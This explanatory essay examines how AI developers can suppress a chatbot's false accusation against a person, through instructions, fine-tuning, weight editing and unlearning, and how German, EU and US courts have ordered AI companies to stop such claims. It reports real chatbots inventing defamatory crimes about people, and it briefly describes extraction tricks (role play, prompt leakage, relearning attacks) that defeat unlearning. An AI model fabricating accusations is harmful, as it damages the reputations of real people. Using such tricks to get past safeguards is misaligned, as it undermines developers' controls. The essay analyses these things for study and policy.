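Filters and source checks fail when the system does not detect that an answer is about the architect. If the model itself had no tendency to call her a fraudster, these failures would matter much less. Arve Hjalmar Holmen sought this kind of change when he asked the regulator to make OpenAI fine-tune its model. A developer can give the model an instruction, train it on better answers, edit the numbers that store a fact, or try to make it unlearn the material behind the claim.

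### A date of birth that OpenAI could not correct

In April 2024, almost a year before the Holmen complaint, noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority about a much less serious error. ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for a public figure, and the privacy campaigner Max Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that public figure. According to the complaint, he asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from producing the date, and the company told him this was impossible. heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but could not correct the data. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) reports the company's explanation that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research".

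The two accounts of OpenAI's reply are compatible if the only block OpenAI offered was as crude as the bans on names that users later discovered in ChatGPT. A developer today could instead supply the right date in an instruction or a document, which would correct the answer in most conversations without changing the model itself.

### Removing a record and suppressing an output

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals that people often confuse. *Removal* eliminates the influence of particular training documents on the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. *Suppression* makes an output less likely, or stops it before the user sees it. The surest way to remove a document's influence is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch, which is extremely expensive. Some methods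 need less retraining, but they work only if the developer prepared for them when first training the model.

Even complete removal doesn't control what the model outputs. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without a particular phone number can produce it anyway, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. They also describe an image generator whose developers had left unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse out of the training data. It could still draw something very like him, because the data included people's own photographs of the character.

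When a model invents a claim, there may be no training document to remove, and nobody has found one behind the story about Holmen. In the architect's case, the documents may be accurate reports of the other Nora Pellworth's trial. A model trained without them would lack true information about that trial and could still guess that an architect had committed fraud.

Removal is more useful if the claim came from a false article, although the developer would have to find every copy and paraphrase of it. Deleting everything about the architect could make matters worse, because the model would have fewer true facts about her and, unless it declined to answer, would be more likely to invent details.

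### An instruction not to say it

The easiest way to suppress the claim is to add a sentence to the system's instructions, such as "The architect Nora Pellworth has no criminal record; a different woman with that name was convicted of fraud." This leaves the weights unchanged and makes the model much less likely to write "convicted" after the architect's name, but does not rule it out. Bogen and colleagues call such instructions "generally imprecise".

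*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared an instruction with several kinds of training as ways to make two small open models forget famous people. The targets were 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia, and the main experiment used 100 of them, one at a time. The table gives results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Each score, from 0 to 100, measures how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in the model's answer. The first three scores should be low after forgetting, and the last should stay high.

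| What the researchers did | Direct questions | Fill in the blank | Hostile prompts | Related facts it should keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.4 | 85.9 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Instructed it to act as if it had forgotten | 1.9 | 26.2 | 10.3 | 55.7 |
| Trained it to prefer invented facts | 38.5 | 46.3 | 41.6 | 55.2 |
| Trained it to answer "I do not know" | 13.4 | 72.7 | 22.8 | 67.4 |
| Unlearning by gradient ascent | 31.6 | 39.1 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
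| Unlearning by negative preference optimisation | 21.0 | 33.4 | 24.8 | 72.6 |

The hostile prompts used tricks such as role play, multiple choice and questions in other languages. The related facts were closely connected to the target but not about it. A model made to forget Stephen King should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

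On Llama 3, the instruction worked best against all three kinds of prompt, but it also made the model withhold much information that it should still have given, and fill-in-the-blank prompts often still drew out what it was meant to hide. On Phi-3 Mini, it reduced the score for direct questions only from 47.4 to 34.6. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each model follows instructions. Newer models follow instructions much better, so these results probably understate what an instruction can do now. The architect's instruction is also easier to follow, since it states one fact and doesn't require the model to pretend not to know a person.

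An instruction such as "Never mention fraud in connection with Nora Pellworth" could reveal the accusation if a user persuaded the model to repeat its instructions. An instruction that explains the mix-up is safer to reveal.

Giving the model instructions becomes impractical when many people need corrections. If 100,000 people each needed a 50-word correction, the instructions would run to five million words. The system would have to add only the corrections relevant to each conversation, so it would need to recognise who the conversation is about.

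### Training on preferred answers

Fine-tuning can build the correction into the weights, so that it no longer takes up space in the context. A common method is *direct preference optimisation*. For each prompt x, the developer supplies a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Training then adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

−log σ( β [ log (P(y⁺|x) / P₀(y⁺|x)) − log (P(y⁻|x) / P₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

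P is the probability under the model in training, and P₀ is the probability under the original model. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. For the architect, y⁺ could be "She has no fraud conviction" and y⁻ could be "She was convicted of fraud".

The loss depends only on how the two answers change relative to each other. If the preferred answer became half as probable as before and the rejected one a hundredth as probable, the loss would still fall. The lost probability would go to other texts, which could include the accusation in different words. The developer can reduce this risk by training on many paraphrases of both answers, but the loss never requires the accusation's probability to be zero.

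Jin and colleagues wanted the model to lose the true descriptions of each famous person, so they used invented ones as the preferred answers. This rewarded the model for making things up, and its score on general trivia fell from 53.5 to 25.8. The architect's developer would use true answers, so it should not cause the same damage.

As the table shows, the model trained to answer "I do not know" declined most direct questions about the person, but its score for filling in blanks fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. A chatbot trained this way might decline to answer "Who is Nora Pellworth?" and still complete the sentence "The architect Nora Pellworth was convicted of". The training also made the model decline questions it should have answered. Its score on direct questions about related facts fell from 85.3 to 45.6.

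### Editing the weights that store a fact

Model editing is meant to make a much smaller change. When a language model processes a name, its layers multiply lists of numbers by large tables of weights, and some of these tables work roughly like lookup tables. A list of numbers, k, represents the name and acts as the key, and multiplying it by the table W gives another list, Wk, which encodes facts associated with the name.

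An editing method called ROME, published in 2022, first looks for the layer that matters most for a fact. It disrupts the model's internal signals, then restores them in one place at a time to see where the correct answer comes back. Next it calculates the list v that would make the model give the desired answer, and changes the table:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk)

The new table maps the key k to exactly v. For any other key j, the output changes by (v − Wk) × (uᵀj)/(uᵀk). ROME uses a u that keeps this change small for keys common in ordinary text, so that the edit leaves most other facts unchanged.

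This method is harder to use when two people share a name. If a prompt begins with only "Nora Pellworth", the key is the same whichever woman the user means, so an edit that clears the architect may also clear the other woman. "The architect Nora Pellworth" should give a somewhat different key, but the developer would have to test whether it is different enough. An invented accusation also might not be stored in the table as a fact. The developer can still change the answer to "Was the architect convicted of fraud?" to "No", but the model may produce the accusation through a different computation when asked other questions.

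Researchers used to report that editing succeeded about 96% of the time. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found an average success rate of 38.5% when they tested six methods on realistic questions that Llama 2 had answered wrongly. The older tests often repeated the exact wording used for the edit. They also replaced each token the model wrote with the correct one before it wrote the next, so an early mistake could not spread. They cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hid anything the model would have written next. One edited model gave the correct answer, "April 1st", to a question about April Fools' Day, then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". An edited chatbot could similarly clear the architect and then accuse her in the next sentence.

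Results varied widely between methods. ROME corrected 58.5% of the Llama 2 errors, but only 41.1% when the question was worded differently, such as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" instead of "To whom was Grete Stern married?" On the newer Llama 3, the figures were 69.1% and 57.0%. Two more recent methods that had scored almost perfectly in the old tests did far worse than ROME in the new ones.

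After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate fell to about 9%, because later edits disrupted earlier ones. A constrained form of fine-tuning did best, at about 40%. The edits also damaged other knowledge, and the average score on unrelated questions was only 21%. A company that receives thousands of complaints would face this problem, unlike a developer with one correction to make. The company would also have to repeat every edit for each new model, because an edit changes only one model's weights.

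These experiments used small models and trivia questions. A developer could put far more work into a single edit about the architect and test it on thousands of wordings. Still, the drop from 96% to 38.5% is a strong reason to ask how a company tested an edit before accepting its success rate.

### Unlearning what the model has absorbed

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make a text more probable. *Gradient ascent*, the simplest kind of unlearning, does the reverse for a collection of texts that the model should forget. If θ stands for all the weights, each step is

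θ′ = θ − η∇ log P(text)

where ∇ log P gives the direction in which the text's log-probability rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. The log-probability can fall without limit, so nothing in the formula tells the model when to stop, and too many steps damage its other abilities. *Negative preference optimisation* weakens the push as the text becomes less likely. Developers usually add a second term that rewards the model for preserving its answers on other subjects.

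Jin and colleagues had the model write its own descriptions of each person and then made it unlearn those, so they did not need the original training documents. With gradient ascent, this preserved related facts better than unlearning the person's Wikipedia page (a score of 79.0 compared with 68.1). The same approach could work for an invented claim, which has no source. A developer could collect the chatbot's accusations against the architect and lower their probability.

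However, lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others. Jin and colleagues found that models trained with gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation tended to give a wrong answer, whereas models told or trained to decline usually refused. A wrong answer counts as success when the goal is to hide a true fact about a celebrity. But a model that no longer completed "was convicted of" with "fraud" might complete it with "theft", which would give the architect a new complaint.

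Unlearning many people at once was harder. Gradient ascent began to severely damage the model when Jin and colleagues applied it to 30 people together. Negative preference optimisation could not make the model forget groups of people without harming what it should have kept.

*Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends these tests to models that fill in many positions of a text together. It uses two existing models without first teaching them the facts, because the purpose is to erase what they memorised in pre-training. Jin and colleagues likewise kept only questions that Llama 3 could answer correctly. The benchmark therefore measures the loss of well-known facts about famous people, and a good score is only indirect evidence that unlearning would stop a model from inventing a claim about someone obscure.

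### What repeated sampling brings back

Most tests of unlearning have the model choose the most likely token every time. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) repeated some of these tests with random sampling. One model had undergone unlearning to make it forget Harry Potter. It appeared to have forgotten when it always chose the most likely token, but its sampled answers still contained facts from the books. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on the chance of a leak was above 10%.

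The limit uses the same statistics as the rule of three, extended to cases in which some leaks occur. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their method analyses fixed prompts, so the limit does not cover the same question worded differently.

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measured how leaks accumulate when users repeat a question. The researchers used questions about fictional authors, so that no model could know the answers from elsewhere. They trained a small Llama model on the answers, then used different unlearning methods to try to remove some of the authors from it. For comparison, they trained another model without those authors. The table shows how often at least one answer revealed the fact to be forgotten, as judged by a separate model, with unrestricted sampling at a temperature of 1.

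| Model | One answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| RULE, the researchers' own method | 0.1% | 4.1% |

The second row is the most relevant to an invented claim. That model was trained without the material to be forgotten, but in 128 attempts it produced a matching answer to most of the questions. Some of the matches may be grading errors, and others are probably lucky guesses. In another test, the researchers asked which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. A model trained without the news article about the change gave the correct number, 669, in at least one of 64 answers. A model could just as easily guess "fraud" if asked what crime an architect committed. Even retraining from scratch, which researchers treat as perfect unlearning,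 does not prevent such guesses.

To reduce leaks, RULE samples many answers to each question from the current model, adds the most revealing ones to the material to be forgotten, trains the model again and repeats the cycle. The remaining leaks were concentrated in a few questions. Within 128 answers, 4.1% of questions leaked, whereas about 12% would have if every question had leaked at a rate of 0.1% per answer. RULE is a large improvement, but a leak rate of 0.1% is still a thousand times one in a million. It did much less well on news articles, with a leakage score of 0.50 out of 1 after 16 answers.

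Scholten and colleagues proposed a different remedy: training the model to give less varied answers about the forgotten subject. This reduced leaks in their own experiments. But when Reisizadeh and colleagues added a version of it to negative preference optimisation, leakage after 128 answers was 76.4%, slightly higher than without it.

The decoder's settings had a large effect on leakage. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, taking just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a threshold called top-p. With top-p at 0.2, asking about the invented authors up to 128 times hardly increased the leakage, even at a temperature of 1. A developer that runs its own chatbot can choose such a setting, but the answers will be less varied.

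### Claims that return through the prompt or further training

Unlearning changes a model's weights, but the model also uses whatever is in its context. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that a user can teach a removed idea back to a model in a prompt. Suppose a developer has perfectly removed the concept of a tiger but kept the concepts of cats, stripes and large animals, which the model needs for other subjects. A user can explain that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can then reason about tigers. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even perfect unlearning needs a filter alongside it. They support this with an argument and illustrations rather than an experiment, but the ability of language models to learn from a prompt is well established.

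A prompt can reintroduce the accusation against the architect with even less explanation. Any useful model needs the concepts of architect, conviction and fraud, so the prompt only has to connect them to her. A search tool can do this by accident if it fetches the other woman's court record, and a model that has unlearned the accusation can then repeat it.

Further training can also reverse unlearning. *RepSelect* (2026) tests for this by having a model unlearn 801 passages about ten of the famous people from the earlier benchmark. An attacker then trains the model on a random half of those passages, and the researchers check whether it can again complete sentences about the same people. This is a demanding test because the attacker already has much of the forgotten text. A newspaper might also reverse unlearning unintentionally by fine-tuning a model on its archive. The archive could include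 reports of the other Nora Pellworth's trial, and training on them could restore the association that the developer had tried to weaken.

### Who controls each layer

A company that runs its own chatbot controls the weights, instructions, search tools, filters and decoder settings. It can apply all the measures described so far and change them whenever someone reports a failure. If it replaces the weights, every user gets the new model.

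A developer has less control when another business builds a product on its model through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program use another. The developer still runs the model and can filter everything that goes in or out. But the customer usually writes the instructions and chooses the documents, and may be able to fine-tune the model. For a correction to apply in the customer's product, the developer would have to put it in the model's weights or in a compulsory filter, or require the customer to add it.

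Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot change their copies. These users can run the model without any filter or instruction, choose settings that make the claim more likely to appear, and train the model further. Only changes made to the weights before release are in every copy, so the developer has to rely on training, editing and unlearning, none of which can guarantee that the model will never produce the claim.

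Google faced this problem with Gemma, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. According to *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, Gemma had fabricated news articles linking the senator and the activist Robby Starbuck to false allegations of child abuse. After questioning a Google representative about this at a Senate hearing, she found that Gemma also answered a question about her with links to fake news articles, and she wrote to Google's chief executive. eWeek's *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Defamation Claim* (2025) reports that Google responded by withdrawing the model from AI Studio, a website where developers can try its models.

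Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* quotes Google's explanation that people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there. "We never intended this," the company wrote on 1 November 2025. Developers could still use Gemma through the API, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). The withdrawal therefore made it harder for casual users to get the accusation, but did not change the model that produced it. Even if Google had also closed the API or released a corrected version, anyone who had already downloaded Gemma could have kept using the old one.

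## What courts have ordered AI companies to stop saying

Google chose how to respond when Gemma accused a senator, but a court can take that choice away from a company by issuing an *injunction*. This is an order to stop, or not to repeat, specified conduct, backed by penalties. An injunction is meant to prevent further false answers, while damages compensate someone for harm already done. The architect would ask for an injunction if she mainly wanted the chatbot to stop calling her a fraudster.

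An injunction has to specify which company it binds, which statement it forbids, whether it also covers repeating other people's statements, and where it applies. The statement is usually the hardest part to define. If a judge forbids only the exact words, the company can comply while its chatbot makes the same accusation in other words. If the judge forbids anything "defamatory" about the person, the company has to guess what that includes and could be penalized for guessing wrong.

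Courts can grant a permanent injunction after a full trial, or a provisional one while the dispute continues. In Germany, someone who wants a provisional order only has to make the facts credible, often with sworn statements. Most of the German decisions described here are provisional, so they came quickly and a later ruling could overturn them.

### The Munich order against Google

The Munich applicants were a publishing house, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines about technology and history. On 20 January 2026, a search for the shop's name and the German word for a fraud scheme produced an AI Overview that began by confirming that the shop was known for dubious business practices. The same search on 26 January produced a different text, which began by confirming that there were signs of fraud schemes. Both overviews cited a law firm's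 article that mentioned neither publisher.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February and asked for a binding promise to stop, with a penalty for each breach. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form. They resubmitted the complaint there. On 10 February a third search produced a text with similar main points, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

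On 28 May, LG München I prohibited Google from asserting or disseminating eight claims about the publishing house:

- It runs fraud schemes or uses dubious business practices, is known for them, or there are signs of them.
- It is connected with certain other companies.
- It lures customers into "subscription traps".
- It relies on telephone calls that never happened, or sends unexpected bills after such calls.
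- It keeps demanding money from customers who have already paid.
- It often changes its names and web addresses to make itself hard to identify.
- It does not unlock digital content that customers have paid for.
- It cannot be reached by telephone and ignores written enquiries.

The subsidiary's list had seven entries and left out the telephone calls and the words about "signs". Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, or detention of its managers.

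The publishers had asked for two more prohibitions. The court refused one because the overviews only implied the claim. It refused the other, on a claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector, for lack of evidence. That claim was not damaging enough for German law to make Google prove it, so the publishers had to show that it was false, and their sworn statement did not mention it. Google did have to show that the factual claims that seriously damaged the publishers' reputation were credible. It pointed to complaints on customer review sites, but the court did not accept reviews by unknown users as evidence that the claims were true. A fraud conviction is certainly damaging, so a developer that repeated the target claim in Germany would probably have to show that the architect had one.

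The court classed the main accusation, that the publishers were known for dubious practices, as an opinion. German law protects opinions more strongly than factual claims, but this one rested on a nonexistent connection with other companies. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the text, which did not express any person's beliefs. The architect's case would be simpler, since anyone can check whether she has a criminal conviction.

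Google argued that it had only displayed information from other websites. German courts require an ordinary search engine to act only after someone has told it about an obvious violation. But the court held that the overviews were Google's own content, because they summarised and evaluated the sources in new words and added claims that were in none of the sources. This made Google directly responsible, whether or not it was at fault. The court added that Google could have compared the overviews with the pages they were based on, but had not done so even after the complaint.

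### Why the order did not name a search query

Google objected that the publishers' request was too vague because it did not specify the search terms. The court rejected the objection in paragraph 22 of the judgment. The order includes images of the overviews and forbids the claims "as shown below", which was enough to identify them without the search terms.

The order applies to what Google publishes, so for a developer under a similar order, a guard that inspects the model's output is a better fit than a filter on prompts. If the developer blocked only the query that led to the complaint, the model could still make the same claim in reply to another question.

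### Why a changed answer was not enough

By the time of the hearing, the search produced a different overview that no longer accused the publishers. Google argued that an update through machine learning had removed the old text, so there was no risk of repetition. The court accepted that the disputed overviews were not appearing at that time, but it found in paragraph 83 that the risk remained because Google had not promised to pay a penalty for any repetition, which is the usual way to remove the risk under German law. It also found that, even on Google's own account, nobody could rule out that its algorithms would display the claims again.

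A court can therefore treat a developer's admission that it cannot guarantee a model will never make a claim as a reason to issue an order. More tests in which the model did not make the claim would probably not have changed the outcome.

The court also refused to limit the injunction to Germany, relying on European rules under which courts in other member states recognise such decisions. A filter that worked only for users in Germany might therefore not be enough to comply, although the order does not apply worldwide.

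Google announced on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal. According to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026), the company expected the case to concern "specific and narrow" errors, not how AI Overviews work in general. No appeal ruling has been publicly reported. The publishers can enforce the order in the meantime.

The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026) suggests that Google may rely on a Berlin decision from 1 June. A perfume company had complained that AI Overviews used its trademarks when recommending cheaper imitations. The court treated the overviews as a form of search result and found that Google had not used the trademarks in its own advertising. *KI Flash* (2026), from the law firm SKW Schwarz, compares the two decisions and argues that they do not necessarily conflict. In Berlin, every statement had a link to a matching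 search result, while the Munich overviews contained claims found in no source. An answer that attributes another woman's conviction to the architect is closer to the Munich case, because no accurate report says that the architect committed fraud.

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, may clarify some of this. In May 2026, an appeal court in Hamm held a company responsible for AI output under unfair competition law and allowed a further appeal, according to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026).

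### Campact v. xAI

The Munich order followed one against Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. On 6 August 2025, Grok replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with the claim that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

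The Hamburg Regional Court (2025) issued an injunction on 23 September, 48 days after the post appeared. It ruled without an oral hearing because the post was still online and the court considered the case urgent. xAI was given the chance to respond but submitted nothing about whether the claim was true. The court held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on Grok's account. It also rejected the idea that readers would discount a post because an AI wrote it. In the court's view, users would trust the statements more because Grok described them as based on facts.

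The order quotes the whole post, including what Grok wrote about four other organisations. In its reasons, the court explained that underlined words determine the scope of the ban, and it discussed only the claim about Campact. The ban therefore presumably does not stop Grok from discussing the other organisations' funding.

This was a stored post at a fixed address, whereas Google generates an AI Overview when someone searches. xAI could delete the post, and Grok could still make the same claim to someone else the next day. The order itself refers to one post, but heise online's *LG Hamburg* describes it as requiring xAI to make sure that Grok stops making the claim. That reading depends on the German doctrine explained below.

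heise online asked Grok afterwards whether taxes funded Campact, and it correctly answered no. When asked about the injunction, Grok replied that it respected the law and adjusted its answers accordingly. One correct answer is weak evidence that xAI fixed the problem, and Grok's description of itself is weaker still, because a model can produce such a sentence whether or not its developer changed anything. There is no public report of a fine for a breach. The main proceedings were still pending when heise online wrote about the case.

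### The Frankfurt refusal

Two weeks before the Hamburg order, the Frankfurt Regional Court refused to stop an AI Overview about penis enlargement surgery. A group of doctors objected to a sentence that described the hidden part of the penis as "severed" and moved outside the body. Surgeons actually cut the ligaments that hold it in place. The doctors feared the description would frighten patients away and sued under competition law, which prohibits dominant companies from unreasonably obstructing other businesses.

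The court read the sentence together with the rest of the overview. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* (2025), the next bullet points explained that surgeons loosen the ligaments, and the court concluded that the statement was "ultimately not false". heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* gives a slightly different reason, that the error was not serious enough in context to count as an unreasonable obstruction. Both report that the court thought a false overview could break competition law. The judges also doubted Google's argument that it had little influence over what its AI produced.

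The Munich and Frankfurt courts applied different laws, so the results are compatible. Both read the challenged words in context. A chatbot could therefore write "Nora Pellworth was convicted of fraud, but she is not the architect of the same name" without asserting the target claim. The developer would have a weaker argument if the correction appeared only after several paragraphs or behind a link. In Munich, Google argued that users could check the linked pages, and the court replied that readers have no reason to do so when an answer makes sense on its own.

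### The core of a prohibited statement

German courts usually tie an injunction to something that has already happened, as the Munich court did with the images and the Hamburg court did with the post. This makes the order definite, but if it were read literally, a newspaper, for example, could evade it by changing one word and printing the accusation again.

Under the *core doctrine* (Kerntheorie), a court order against a specific act also covers acts that differ only in minor ways and share its characteristic core. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted this approach in 2006. A statement's core is roughly what it conveys to an ordinary reader about the person.

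Suppose a German court bans the claim that the architect has a fraud conviction, as it appeared in a particular answer. The ban would also cover "She was found guilty of fraud", even with a date or the name of a prison added, because the core of the claim is the same. This is useful in cases like James Keene's, where Google allegedly repeated an old accusation in June 2026 and added the prison's location. "She was convicted of theft" and "She was charged with fraud" have different cores, so the architect would need a new order if the chatbot began to make either claim.

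The doctrine has limits because a fine for disobeying an injunction is partly a punishment, and a company must be able to tell in advance what could lead to one. The Federal Court of Justice has held that an order cannot extend to conduct that was not part of the original dispute, even if the conduct is similar and equally unlawful. It has also held that one unlawful picture does not entitle a person to a ban on all similar photographs of themselves. The court has to judge each photograph separately, because whether it is lawful depends on the person's privacy and the public's interest in that case.

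A ban on a claim about a conviction is easier to extend to new sentences, because the claim is false in every context. The doctrine therefore protects the architect much more than a ban on exact words would, although a court would still have to judge quotations and fiction in context.

Some orders are broader from the start. In March 2026 the Amsterdam District Court (2026) prohibited xAI from generating images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their consent. The court did not limit the ban to particular pictures or people. It also ordered xAI to explain in writing how it had complied. An equivalent order about text might forbid a chatbot from inventing criminal convictions for anyone, which is far more than the architect needs.

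### Equivalent content under EU law

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the same problem for social networks in Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland (case C-18/18, 2019). A Facebook user had shared an article about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, and added insults such as "corrupt oaf". An Austrian court ordered Facebook to stop publishing her picture with the same insults or with words of equivalent meaning. Facebook objected that European law bars courts from making a host monitor everything its users post.

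The Court of Justice held that a national court can order a host to remove posts identical to one it has found unlawful, whoever wrote them. A national court can also order the removal of equivalent posts if the message remains "essentially unchanged" and the post contains elements that the order specifies, such as the person's name. The differences in wording must also not force the host to assess the content independently. The Court explained that a host could then rely on automated search tools. European law does not prevent a national court from applying such an order worldwide, as long as the order respects international law.

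These conditions are hard to meet when two people share a name. Deciding which woman a post is about, or whether it denies the accusation, may require a real assessment, and a host could then argue that the order does not cover the post. In 2019 the Court could describe equivalent content as something software finds almost mechanically. Classifiers have since become much better at recognising meaning, but this makes the third condition harder to apply, because a capable classifier makes the sort of assessment that the Court did not want to demand of a host.

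Glawischnig-Piesczek also concerns posts by users, and the rule against general monitoring protects companies that host other people's material. The Munich court held that Google cannot rely on those protections for AI Overviews. If other courts agree, an AI developer might have to prevent equivalent statements even when recognising them requires judgment. The Berlin decision shows that the classification is still in dispute, and neither German decision settles how far Glawischnig-Piesczek applies to text that a model generates.

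### The American rule against prior restraint

An American court would be much less willing to issue an order like the Munich one. US constitutional law has a strong presumption against *prior restraint*, an official order forbidding speech before it takes place. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that allowed judges to shut down newspapers for publishing scandalous and defamatory material. Under the traditional view, a libelled person can claim damages but cannot have a court silence the speaker.

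The Supreme Court has not decided whether a judge may forbid someone from repeating a particular statement after a trial has shown it to be false. The question came up in Tory v. Cochran (2005), a case about an injunction against a former client who had picketed the offices of the lawyer Johnnie Cochran. Cochran died before the decision, and the Court set aside the injunction without settling the question.

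Many lower courts now permit a narrow injunction after such a finding. In Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen (2007), a California woman had told people that a neighbouring restaurant and bar sold alcohol to minors and served tainted food, among other things. After a trial found her statements defamatory, the state's supreme court held that a judge could forbid her to repeat them. It also narrowed the original order, which would have stopped her from complaining to government officials and would have bound people who were not parties to the case. The woman could ask the court to change the order if circumstances changed. That option would matter in the architect's case if the architect were ever really convicted.

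In Texas, a judge can order someone to delete a statement after finding it defamatory, but cannot forbid the same or similar speech in future. The Texas Supreme Court set out this rule in Kinney v. Barnes (2014). Robert Kinney, a legal recruiter, had sued his former employer over a web page that accused him of taking part in a kickback scheme. He wanted the page removed and similar statements banned. The court reasoned that a statement's meaning and legality depend on its context, so even a narrow ban could stop lawful speech. For example, a false statement can become true, or a witness may need to repeat it in court. The court also noted that speakers can easily evade a ban on exact words, while a wider ban will cover speech that nobody has found unlawful.

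The distinction between deleting a statement and repeating it is hard to apply to chatbots. Grok's post about Campact was stored text, so a Texas court could have ordered its removal after a trial. But a chatbot usually generates an answer when a user asks for it, so there may be nothing to delete except a saved conversation. An order not to accuse the architect again would restrict future statements, and Kinney appears to rule that out in Texas if the chatbot's output counts as protected speech.

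American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that it was. If other courts did the same, the presumption against prior restraint would have less force. But users also have a right to receive information, which could protect a chatbot's answers even if the model has no rights of its own. American law has no settled equivalent of the Munich court's compromise, which gave Google's freedom of expression some weight, but less than a human author's.

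### How specific an American order must be

Federal courts must also follow Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, and not by referring to the complaint or another document. The Hamburg order quotes the post but also refers to an exhibit, so a federal judge would have to draft it differently.

The rule makes it difficult to forbid paraphrases. In McCarthy v. Fuller (2015), a federal appeals court set aside an injunction that covered a list of statements and "similar statements". The jury had found defamation without specifying which statements were defamatory, so the order could have forbidden speech that no jury had found defamatory. When a German judge bans one published version, the core doctrine extends the ban to close variants, but an American judge has to define in the order any variants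 it covers. A broad definition increases the risk that an appeals court will reject the order.

No US court appears to have ordered an AI company to stop its system making a false claim about a person. Jeffery Battle's case against Microsoft went to arbitration, Mark Walters lost to OpenAI, and Robby Starbuck settled with Meta. The closest American example concerns copyright. Music publishers sued Anthropic because its Claude models reproduced song lyrics, and in January 2025 a federal judge approved a voluntary agreement in which the company promised to keep its existing safeguards against this. The agreement also gave the publishers a way to report failures, but it did not require Anthropic to guarantee that no lyric would ever appear.

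### The same answers under three kinds of order

Suppose a court finds that the architect has no fraud conviction and forbids the developer to say that she has one. A ban on the exact sentence "Nora Pellworth was convicted of fraud" would not cover any of the five answers that assert the target claim. The table shows how the three broader approaches would likely treat those answers and the summary of a pasted article. No court has ruled on such a set of answers, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about several of them.

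| Answer | German order with the core doctrine | EU conditions for hosts | Narrow US order after a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A jury found her guilty of swindling her clients" | Probably covered, as the accusation is the same | Uncertain, as "she" and "swindling" need interpretation | Uncertain unless the order defines paraphrases |
| The German translation | Probably covered | Probably covered if the context names her | Probably covered |
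| "Yes", after a question about her conviction | Probably covered, as the question supplies the meaning | Uncertain, as the reply contains none of the specified elements | Probably covered, as it affirms the forbidden statement |
| "She was reportedly convicted of fraud" | Probably covered, especially if the order also bans disseminating the claim | Probably covered if the context names her | Uncertain, as the order may cover only direct assertions |
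| Accurate summary of a pasted article that accuses her | Possibly covered if the order bans disseminating the claim | Uncertain | Probably not covered |
| Two true statements that merge the women | Covered only if readers cannot avoid the false conclusion | Probably not covered, as someone must work out that there are two women | Probably not covered, as neither sentence is the one found false |

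The denial, the quotation that corrects the error, the hint about court records and the chapter of a novel should fall outside all three, at least when the user can see that the novel is fiction. But a developer that fears a fine may install a filter that also blocks the denial and the correction, although no judge has ordered their removal.

Much of the uncertainty in the table comes from the shared name. The architect can reduce it by asking for an order that identifies her by her profession, date of birth and best-known buildings, and expressly permits accurate reports about the other Nora Pellworth. The developer would then at least know which woman the order protects.

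## Whether an order can demand what cannot be guaranteed

Suppose a court orders the developer never to repeat that the architect has a fraud conviction, and the order makes clear which Nora Pellworth it protects. Courts often prohibit a result first and ask later whether the company could have prevented it, and a company that cannot make its chatbot reliable can still switch part of it off. The developer could argue that an absolute order is improper because courts do not order the impossible and no useful chatbot can exclude the claim completely, but that argument overlooks both points.

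### When a repeated statement leads to a penalty

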